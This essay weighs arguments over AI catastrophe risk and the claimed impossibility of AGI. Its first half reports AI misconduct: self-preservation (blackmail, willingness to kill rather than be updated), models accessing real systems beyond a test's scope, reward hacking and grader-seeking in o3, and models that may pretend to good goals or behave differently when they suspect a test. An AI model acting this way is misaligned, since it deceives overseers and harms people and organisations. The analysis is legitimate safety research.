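A low starting probability needs a reason too. We eat a coworker's cookies, although a poisoned one would look the same, because people have shared food at work countless times and poisoners have been extremely rare. That record is evidence even for someone who distrusts this particular coworker. We have no such record for AI, because no model has yet been in a position to overpower humanity. We can safely ignore a possibility we cannot test for when we have independent grounds to think it very unlikely. Anyone who assumes we have the same grounds for AI is assuming that models resemble coworkers, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

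The useful disagreement is about whether training changes the goals of models that would otherwise behave badly, or only their behaviour. If it always changed their goals, the 0.30 probability for openly bad models would move to well-meaning ones, raising their total to 0.80. If it changed only their behaviour, the 0.30 would move to pretending models, and a friendly model would be equally likely to be well-meaning or pretending. Developers would see a friendly model in either case, so they need evidence other than friendly behaviour to find out what training changed.

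### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer observations in support of their view. Their supplement lists six, under the heading that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness":

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and blackmailed.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
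- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- An update made ChatGPT extremely flattering.
- Chatbots drew some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what we would expect if models had alien drives, and not at all if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is distinctly human, and note that Hitler was a real person.

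The six cases count against the idea that it is easy to make AIs nice. But blackmail, cheating and flattery are about as likely from a model with human faults as from one with alien drives, so they barely change the odds between those two. Yudkowsky and Soares have ruled out one rival to their theory and treated that as support for the theory itself, although another rival explains the cases equally well. Someone who treats good behaviour as proof of good goals makes the same mistake by overlooking the possibility that the model is pretending.

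The critics' reading is also hard to refute. Models learn from human writing, which describes nearly every kind of wrongdoing and foolishness, so almost anything a model does will have a human precedent. If any precedent is enough to make a behaviour human, almost no incident could count against the critics' reading. Behaviour without an obvious human precedent would be a better test. S.K. cites a preoccupation with spirals that appeared in GPT-4o and some Claude models. The supplement mentions conversations between models that turn into gibberish, and a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. These are difficult to explain as ordinary human faults. However, the models that researchers made malicious with bad advice behaved like familiar human villains.

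Even if one side clearly won this debate, that would not settle how dangerous AI is. A commenter on a crosspost of Barnett and colleagues' essay calls alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be just as dangerous. S.K. similarly argues that if models have human drives, keeping them safe may be no easier than keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare in models, as it is in people. They add that because Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, the two should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people. This may show that Yudkowsky and Soares are inconsistent, but it does not reassure a reader who is also nervous about superintelligent people.

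Alien motives don't guarantee disaster either. *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be* suggests that an AI with strange motives might still be reliable enough to use outside the conditions of its training. Its author is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but shares their alarm at having to try it.

### What either side would count against itself

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the way to learn what an AI will pursue is to look at how it behaves in strange and high-pressure conditions. If misbehaviour there supports their theory, then good behaviour there must count against it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI has alien drives, and expects it to misbehave under pressure with 90% probability if it has them and 60% if it doesn't. Seeing misbehaviour should raise the reader's estimate to 50%, and not seeing it should lower the estimate to about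 14%. A reader who would raise the estimate in the first case but leave it unchanged in the second is being inconsistent.

But their supplement also warns that lessons from language models may not carry over to a superintelligence, which might modify itself or come from a new kind of algorithm. That may be true, but it weakens the six cases as evidence as much as it weakens the good behaviour. Anyone who counts the misbehaviour of present models as evidence but dismisses their good behaviour has to explain why only the misbehaviour would carry over.

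The critics should also have to say what would count against their own view. They wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task). In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another company, mainly to learn how a test would score them, which arguably fits that description. If so, the incident doesn't count against the critics' view, much as they say that nothing counts against the opposing view. They could make their view easier to refute by saying in advance how large an incident, or how much concealment, would change their minds.

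### Unfalsifiable, hard to test, or circular

The claim that a model is pretending to have good goals can be tested. Evidence that the model behaves worse when it believes no one is watching would support the claim, and so might a reading of its internal activity. But the claim is hard to test in advance if the model would wait to act until it could win, because the clearest evidence would then come too late for people to try again. An argument for the claim also begs the question if its only support is a starting probability that nobody would accept without already believing in hidden bad goals. Barnett and colleagues therefore have good grounds for their complaint about testing, and for their complaint about circularity when someone argues this way.

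Even if the claim that a model is pretending were unfalsifiable, this would not help the critics. If no possible observation could distinguish a pretending model from a well-meaning one, a reader would have no more reason to assume the model is well-meaning than to assume it is pretending. High confidence in a claim that is hard to check should make a reader suspicious. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and present behaviour doesn't support that degree of confidence.

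Predictions without a date raise a similar problem. A disaster would refute everyone who said it would never happen, but a quiet year does not refute those who said it would happen eventually. Quiet years can still be evidence against a prediction. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a disaster in the next 20 years, spread evenly over that period, should lower the chance of one within the period to 33% after ten years without one. But if a theory implies that nothing will happen until AI systems are strong enough to win, its defenders should accept that quiet years before then neither refute nor confirm it.

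Some defenders answer that the case for danger is logical, so it is silly to ask for empirical evidence. Another commenter on the crosspost says that if he can think of a strategy for deceiving one's trainers, that is enough reason to worry that a superhuman model might use it. Reasoning does count as support, and a doubter can follow it. But like the orthogonality thesis, this argument shows only that something is possible, not how likely a trained model is to do it.

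### Incidents and risk ratings in 2026

The assumption that we see only good behaviour was a simplification. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off.

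Such conduct looks rarer in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. The search found four incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as severe. These figures do not show how often the models resisted temptation, because most of the transcripts probably offered nothing comparable to resist. In all four incidents, the model had also been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error, so a well-meaning model could have accessed real systems by mistake.

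Anthropic did count incidents of this kind against its earlier view. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", and the rating stayed there for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating.

The rating rests on more than good behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. It draws on the company's experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the particular training it used, and its assessment of the finished models. Experience with earlier models would not persuade someone who suspects that those models were pretending too. Evidence about what different kinds of training produce is more useful to that person,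 because it bears on how likely a model is to be pretending rather than well-meaning. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Models that suspect a test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good goals when the model can recognise the test, and this problem has grown. In 96% of runs of one test for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Noticing a test is not a sign of bad goals, since a careful driver also knows when an examiner is in the car. But a model that is only pretending to have good goals has every reason to pass a test it recognises.

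Suppose a model that only pretends to have good goals misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspects a test, ten runs without misbehaviour favour good goals over pretence by about 1,000 to one. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, it misbehaves in only 2% of all runs, and ten clean runs favour good goals by just 1.2 to one. A hundred clean runs favour them by only about 7.5 to one. Developers can compensate by running more tests, but only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

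cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a different measure from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator used tools for reading a model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The score was high in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is the right complaint. A model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test gives much better evidence of its goals than one that was merely good during the test.

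### The reward-seeking experiment

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate two explanations of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually an automated process) scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model whose goal is to do what its developers want and a model whose goal is to score well will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore gave models beliefs under which the two goals would lead to different behaviour. They instilled these beliefs through further training instead of stating them in the instructions, because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test. One model that recognised such a test reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

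Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model followed its developers, the first copy would break the promise less often than the second.

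| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions leaned towards the grader, the later one far more strongly. The average across 14 coding evaluations showed a similar trend. When the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, behaviour changed comparatively little during training, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

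This result supports line 2 of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument without relying on evolution or on a count of possible goals. A person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can accept the result, and should then think it more likely that a model behaves well for the wrong reason. The result also counters the objection that nobody could test this hypothesis. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues said they knew of no specific evidence for hidden motives. Some now exists, but it concerns pleasing a grader, and wanting a high score is very different from wanting to kill everyone. The versions of o3 were also unfinished and lacked the safety training that a released model receives, so the percentages do not describe what the public uses.

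## The claimed proof that learning cannot produce AGI

What training does to a model's goals would matter much less if training could never produce an AI with human-level abilities. People who doubt that it can usually point to the weaknesses of current models, but *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof. It concludes that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. The paper is mainly for cognitive scientists, whom it urges to stop treating AI systems as models of the human mind, and it is not about catastrophe. But if the proof works, companies cannot build AGI the way they are trying to, and critics could use it against the first step of Carlsmith's argument.

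### What "intractable" means

Some problems that a computer could solve with unlimited time would take too long in practice. Suppose a delivery company wants the best route through n towns. A method that took n² steps would need 10,000 steps for 100 towns. A method that took 2ⁿ steps would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more towns in the same time.

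A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it, and intractable otherwise. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this difference matters to philosophy, including the debate about machine intelligence, as well as to engineering.

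Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking can be understood as computation, so they agree that a computer could in principle reproduce it. But they deny that anyone could find the right program in a realistic amount of time.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a distribution D, which determines how likely each pair is to appear. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must produce a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves roughly as people do.

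"Roughly" is a very low bar. Let s be a situation described by n binary digits, B the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours a person might show in situation s. If A(s) is what the program does in that situation, Ingenia succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The small margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

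Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning, and their main result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that the task is intractable. They reason that real engineers, who have worse data and a harder goal than Ingenia, cannot succeed if Ingenia cannot.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which establishes that a problem is intractable by showing that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for another problem already known to be intractable. Here the other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance.

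Suppose a box has 100 switches and one light. You receive records of switch settings and whether the light was on for each. You know that either some short, fast program predicts the light perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to work out which.

This is hard, even though the two cases are very different, because a short program can produce results that look random to anyone who doesn't know the program, as a good cipher does. Testing every candidate is impractical too, since there are more programs 300 binary digits long than atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, given a standard assumption about computation.

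The reduction then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method could solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Give that method the records from the box, treating the switch settings as situations and the light as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new records. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
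5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

### Two distributions called D

The problem is in line 2. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance as having "no special connection to human cognition", so a method that learned human behaviour quickly might fail completely on the box without contradiction.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024; published in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026) makes this objection. The letter D first stands for the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a fast process could generate, and the appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program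 can generate, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. It does not show that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics still applies, so the proof would show that no fast method can learn to label those photographs. Yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. Because someone could argue that they succeeded at an intractable task by luck, Guerzhoy adds a simpler case, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The proof would imply that this is intractable too, even though a beginner could write a program to do it.

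The early networks succeeded on ImageNet partly because their design suited pictures. Computer scientists call this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias. No bias helps with every possible problem, but real problems have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. Human chess moves, for instance, must follow the rules of chess. Nobody knows whether any inductive bias would make human behaviour as a whole learnable, and the theorem does not address the question.

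Human behaviour also fails to fit the theorem in a simpler way. In a great many conversations, "I don't know" is something a person might say, whereas a random string of letters almost never is. A program that always answered "I don't know" would therefore probably clear Ingenia's bar on ordinary conversations, despite being useless. Van Rooij and colleagues could set a higher bar without invalidating their theorem for arbitrary distributions, but they would still need to show that human behaviour is hard to learn to that standard.

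They do not appear to have published a formal reply. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and a post by van Rooij on X both suggest it matters that the proof covers only distributions a fast process can generate. This restriction narrows the range but still admits distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would produce.

### An equivocation, and a premise that would repair it

With its steps written out, the argument is:

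1. No fast method can solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Anyone who built a human-like AI by machine learning would have solved AI-by-Learning with a fast method.
3. So nobody can build a human-like AI by machine learning.

If AI-by-Learning means learning any distribution at all, the theorem supports line 1, but line 2 is false, because an engineer who wants a human-like AI needs to learn only one distribution. If AI-by-Learning means learning the distribution of human behaviour, line 2 is reasonable, but nobody has proved line 1. The fault is equivocation, which is unusually hard to notice here because the term that changes meaning is a single letter in a formula.

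A defender could repair the argument by adding the premise that human behaviour is one of the distributions no fast method can learn. That premise is nearly the conclusion, so offering it without evidence would beg the question. But there could be independent evidence for it, since people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms produce output that no known fast method can predict from examples. If enough of human behaviour were like that, the premise might be true.

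Guerzhoy considers this repair and finds several obstacles. Working memory is small, so people write down intermediate steps, and a learner that saw those steps would have an easier task. Nearly all the algorithms people follow may already be known, and a learner could find their code in its training data. The clearest cases of unpredictable behavior are also unnatural. If a spy enciphers a message with a secret random key used only once, no learner can predict the resulting text, but neither can any other person. Fortnow argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that learning systems manage complexity through probability. A system could treat the spy's message as random and still predict the rest of the spy's day as well as a colleague would.

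Without the extra premise, the argument gives a neutral reader reason to believe only the weaker conclusion that no learning method succeeds at everything, so success at some tasks does not guarantee success at the rest. With the premise added but undefended, the argument persuades only those who already agree. Guerzhoy acknowledges that the objection does not prove that learning human behaviour is tractable.

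### P, NP and the evolution of minds

In the later paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) suggests that arguments of this type may also beg the question by assuming that P is not equal to NP.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. For example, finding an exam timetable in which no student has two exams at once can be very hard, but checking a finished timetable is easy. Every problem in P is also in NP. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it by June 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) asked whether AI might change that.

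A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Perfect-vs-Chance is hard in this sense, so the Ingenia Theorem depends on there being no fast methods for such problems. (Strictly, it also needs the assumption that methods using random choices would not help.)

Guerzhoy's argument is addressed to physicalists, who hold that human beings and their minds are entirely physical:

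1. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language.
2. If P ≠ NP, producing such organisms is intractable.
3. So either P = NP, or something extraordinarily improbable happened on Earth.

Guerzhoy thinks that a physicalist who has to choose should doubt P ≠ NP, as a few computer scientists do. If so, a sceptic who assumes P ≠ NP without argument is relying on a premise the physicalist has reason to reject.

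But the physicalist can take a third option and reject line 2, for a reason given in Guerzhoy's earlier paper. A well-known NP-hard problem asks whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions. Some lists are easy, and a fast method exists for every list in which each condition involves only two choices. A particular list isn't necessarily hard just because the general problem is. *10 quick takes about AGI* also notes that results of this kind mainly concern fully general solutions. Similarly, P ≠ NP could be true even if producing a talking ape was one of the easier cases.

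Assuming P ≠ NP does not beg the question, because decades of failed attempts to find fast methods for NP-hard problems support it, and a person undecided about AGI can accept that evidence. The step from P ≠ NP to the claim that building a mind is hard is doubtful, and the Ingenia argument fails there too. However, Guerzhoy is right that anyone who accepts all three of line 2, physicalism and P ≠ NP has to believe in extraordinary luck.

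Evolution solved a different problem from Ingenia's. It did not learn from samples of human behaviour, and it had no target to match, since any creature that reproduced counted as a success. Its success would therefore not refute her theorem, even if the theorem were about people. Evolution does show that minds can arise without anyone solving AI-by-Learning. But it took billions of years, and our existence is weak evidence that the process was easy or likely, because anyone who wonders how likely minds were to evolve must live somewhere that they did.

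Children are better evidence, because billions of them have learned to act like people after observing a tiny fraction of human behaviour for a few years, starting with a brain that evolution has shaped. Ingenia may use any method, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thinking is computation, so if no feasible method could learn human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children do it. Children have bodies and parents as well as examples, so the comparison doesn't show that an engineer could do the same with text, but it does suggest that the right starting structure makes the problem much easier than the worst case.

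### "You are not testing it critically enough"

Many people find today's chatbots strikingly human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the theorem rules out such AI, so if you think your AI is very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". This would be a fair inference if they had proved that no such AI could exist, because we could then reject any apparent example without testing it.

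Without the proof, the remark means that no test result can count against the conclusion, because an AI's failures are taken to confirm that it is not human-like and its passes are taken to show that the test was too easy. Someone undecided about whether AI can become human-like has no reason to discount the passes in advance.

The paper also cites evidence that does not depend on the theorem. In some studies, models looked human-like in casual tests but not in stricter ones, for instance on speech recognition and less common features of language. Other work it cites suggests that some abilities seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models because of how researchers scored them. A neutral reader should conclude from this that impressive conversation is a poor test of human-likeness.

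These studies are much weaker evidence that the gap can never close. The models they tested would have failed strict tests whether human-likeness was impossible or just some years away, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1. To tell them apart, researchers would need to fix a strict test in advance and see whether later models do better on it. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a testable prediction of this kind, that no model trained purely on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Guerzhoy notes that the success of GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, may have falsified it. The prediction was probably wrong, but readers learned something from it because a correct sum counted against it, rather than as a sign that the question was too easy.

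### Who has to prove that a method exists

Van Rooij and colleagues also make a demand that could be justified even if their theorem fails. They argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable is claiming that a search will succeed in practice, and so must prove both that a feasible search method exists and that they have it.

A feature from Imperial College London reports that the leaders of several AI companies, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, believe that AGI is inevitable in some form. That is a very strong claim, and it needs supporting reasons. "The brain is a kind of computer, so we will build one like it" is not enough, because a thing can be possible in principle and still be out of reach. Van Rooij and colleagues are right about this, and their point usefully corrects people who treat the date of AGI's arrival as the only open question.

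Requiring a mathematical proof is unreasonable, however. In 1900 nobody could have proved that there was a feasible way to design an aeroplane, but successful gliders and ever lighter engines were good reasons to expect one. The evidence for AGI could be similar, such as a steady rise in the range of tasks that AI systems complete. Such evidence can justify high confidence, though not certainty.

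The demand is unfair to people who say only that AGI is likely, or likely enough to prepare for. Carlsmith gave the first step of his argument a probability of about 65%. If a reader lowers that to 20% and keeps his figure of about 8% for the remaining steps combined, the conclusion still has a probability of about 1.6%. That is far above 0.1%, the probability above which it is worth taking a measure that would fully prevent a loss a thousand times its cost.

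The demand for a proof also supports a weaker conclusion than the one the paper draws. If believers in inevitability fail to produce a proof, the reader should stop calling AGI inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. But to call AGI astronomically unlikely, the reader would need the theorem to apply to human behaviour.

### Human-likeness and dangerous ability

Even if someone repaired the proof and showed that no feasible method could learn to behave like a person, that would not show that AI is safe, or even that it could not outperform people.

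Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" AI, as if the two went together, but a chess program is far above human level without being human-like. Ingenia's measure counts a behaviour as correct only if a person might show it. A system that solved 900 out of 1,000 hacking problems, always by methods no person would think of, would score zero on that measure, but its lack of resemblance to people would make no difference to the owners of the hacked computers.

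Carlsmith's first step requires AI systems to outperform people at tasks that bring power, not to make convincing small talk or make the same errors as people. Engineers can also train for results directly, using reinforcement learning to reward a program for winning a game or passing a software test, whether or not its solution resembles what a person would do. Ingenia's task is to match human behaviour, so a proof that she must fail would not settle what this kind of training can achieve.

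The paper tries to extend its result from whole minds to large parts of them, such as reasoning, planning and problem-solving. It argues that if engineers could feasibly build every part and feasibly combine them, they could feasibly build the whole, which would contradict the theorem. But this rules out only doing both. Each part could still be feasible on its own, and the difficulty could lie in joining them into something human. A system that could plan, write software and persuade might still be dangerous even if its abilities fitted together in an inhuman way.

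A critic could answer that catastrophe requires general ability and that a collection of narrow skills would fail at the first unexpected obstacle. This is a serious argument about capability, and evidence can bear on it. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents shows that AI systems can get past real obstacles, at least in hacking. Finding out how far such skill extends to unfamiliar settings requires testing what AI systems can do there, rather than measuring how closely they resemble people.

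A lack of human-likeness would not be reassuring in itself either. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the errors of AI systems, measured against human behaviour, "cannot be contained to be small". If that were true of a very capable system, people would find it harder to predict what it would do, and their experience with human colleagues would be a worse guide to whether they could trust it.

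## Arguments that machines cannot think as people do

Van Rooij and colleagues argued only that no one could find a program that behaves like a person. Other critics argue that no such program is possible, or that a machine running one would not really be thinking.

### The brain as a complex system

In 2023 Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument roughly as follows:

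1. AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts their behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine as intelligent as a human, or more so.
6. So AGI is impossible.

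Landgrebe and Smith at one point describe "complex" systems as those that nobody can model well enough for technology to rely on the predictions. Rapaport observes that this description makes line 4 true almost by definition. But line 2 then includes the claim that nobody can model the brain that well, which a reader undecided about AGI has no reason to grant.

They also offer a definition that avoids this problem. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon 2024) lists the seven features they attribute to complex systems. Among other things, such systems draw energy from outside, their parts and boundaries change over time, and they are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. A reader can check whether brains have these features without holding any view about AI. With this definition, however, line 4 needs evidence. Chaos alone isn't enough,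 because several bodies moving under gravity can behave chaotically, yet NASA has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid and brought samples home. The weather a month ahead is much harder to predict, though, and a brain may be even harder.

Rapaport divides line 4 into the claim that no known method can model complex systems and the claim that no possible method could. The argument needs the second claim, but most of the evidence supports only the first. Landgrebe and Smith go through existing methods and explain where each falls short. They add that a new method would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought no such advance would come. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton could have said the same about their subject.

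Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but they have no comparable proof about brains. They do argue briefly that anything a computer runs is a rule-governed "logic system", and that a logic system can model only other logic systems. Simon answers that this confuses what a model is with what it represents. A flat map, for example, can represent a mountain.

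Repeated failure is still a reason to doubt that anyone will soon predict a brain's activity cell by cell. Whether AGI requires such predictions depends on line 3.

### Copying the brain or matching its results

Rapaport distinguishes simulation, which reproduces what a system achieves, from emulation, which also reproduces how the system achieves it. Two programs that alphabetize names by different methods simulate each other, but neither emulates the other. He argues that most AI researchers want only simulation, and that an AGI would need to fall within the range of human ability rather than copy a particular person's brain. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

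Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say nobody can even roughly model a parrot that solves a new problem while looking for food. They also hold that people can build a device to meet a set of requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But an engineer might not need such a model. Developers of language models already work without one, which is why they have to test their systems after training. This removes much of the support for line 3, though it is unlikely to reassure someone worried about safety.

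The demand for prediction is also ambiguous. A weather program can generate a realistic storm without forecasting next month's storm. Similarly, a program might behave as people generally do without predicting what any particular person will say next. Simon makes this objection by distinguishing between emulating a kind of brain and an individual brain.

He finds another ambiguity in an argument that he attributes to an earlier article by Landgrebe and Smith. The argument is that people cope in a world full of complex systems, but a computer could cope only by modelling those systems accurately, which is impossible. "Coping" could mean doing as well as someone with accurate models, which people don't do, or just getting by, which a computer might also do without accurate models. Landgrebe and Smith agree that this argument is flawed but deny that their book relies on it.

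One of the book's more testable claims was that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. If there are 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, there are 10³⁰ possible conversations of ten turns, but a learner that can generalise doesn't need an example of each one. There are also more possible games of chess than atoms in the observable universe, and programs play well in positions that have never come up before.

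ChatGPT appeared in the same week as Landgrebe and Smith's book. Rapaport thought the chatbot arguably did what they had ruled out, though without understanding what it was saying. In the 2025 second edition, Landgrebe and Smith kept their core argument and applied it to language models, which they regard as mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. They have also argued that ChatGPT lacks general intelligence because it can respond only to prompts related to its training material. This claim is testable if they say beforehand what would count as an unrelated prompt.

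If "complex" means "impossible to model", the argument persuades only people who already agree. If the word refers to the seven features, the argument gives a neutral reader reason to accept only a weaker conclusion, that present mathematics cannot predict a particular brain in detail.

### The Gödel argument

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, the philosopher J. R. Lucas relied on a theorem. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier shows that minds are not machines.

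A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent system S that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S could prove G, it would be inconsistent. So S cannot prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

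The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains how Lucas uses this result. His argument is roughly:

1. Whatever a machine can prove about arithmetic corresponds to the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine cannot prove G.
3. A human being can see that G is true.
4. So the human mind is not that machine.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but this would create a different machine with a new unprovable sentence. Lucas therefore thinks he can answer anyone who proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind.

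The problem is in line 3. Gödel's theorem establishes that G is true if S is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. A person does better than the machine only if she knows that S is consistent. She may be able to know this about a familiar system such as ordinary arithmetic, which Gerhard Gentzen proved consistent using assumptions from outside it. But Lucas's opponent proposes that S is the person's own mind, so she would have to know that all of her mathematical reasoning is consistent.

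Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If the person is a consistent machine, she cannot prove that she is consistent. Someone undecided about whether minds are machines will therefore be undecided about whether the person can prove her own consistency. Line 3 begs the question unless it has independent support.

Lucas tries to provide that support. He grants that people contradict themselves but says they do so by mistake and correct the mistake when they notice it. He argues that an inconsistent machine would leave its contradictions in place and, because anything follows from a contradiction in standard logic, would be prepared to assert anything. However, a machine could have a contradiction that it never uses, or follow a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Lucas also suggests that we must assume our own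 consistency in order to think. A machine could make the same assumption, but neither people nor machines would know they were consistent just by assuming it.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that the system behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" to show that people have a similar limitation. Other people can assert it consistently but Lucas can't, and nobody would conclude that they have a kind of mind he lacks.

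### Penrose's reply to his critics

In 1994 the physicist Roger Penrose presented a new version of the argument. He imagines a formal system F containing every method of proof that people could in principle use, and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
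3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just deduced that it is true from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to do the same.
5. That is a contradiction, so I am not F.

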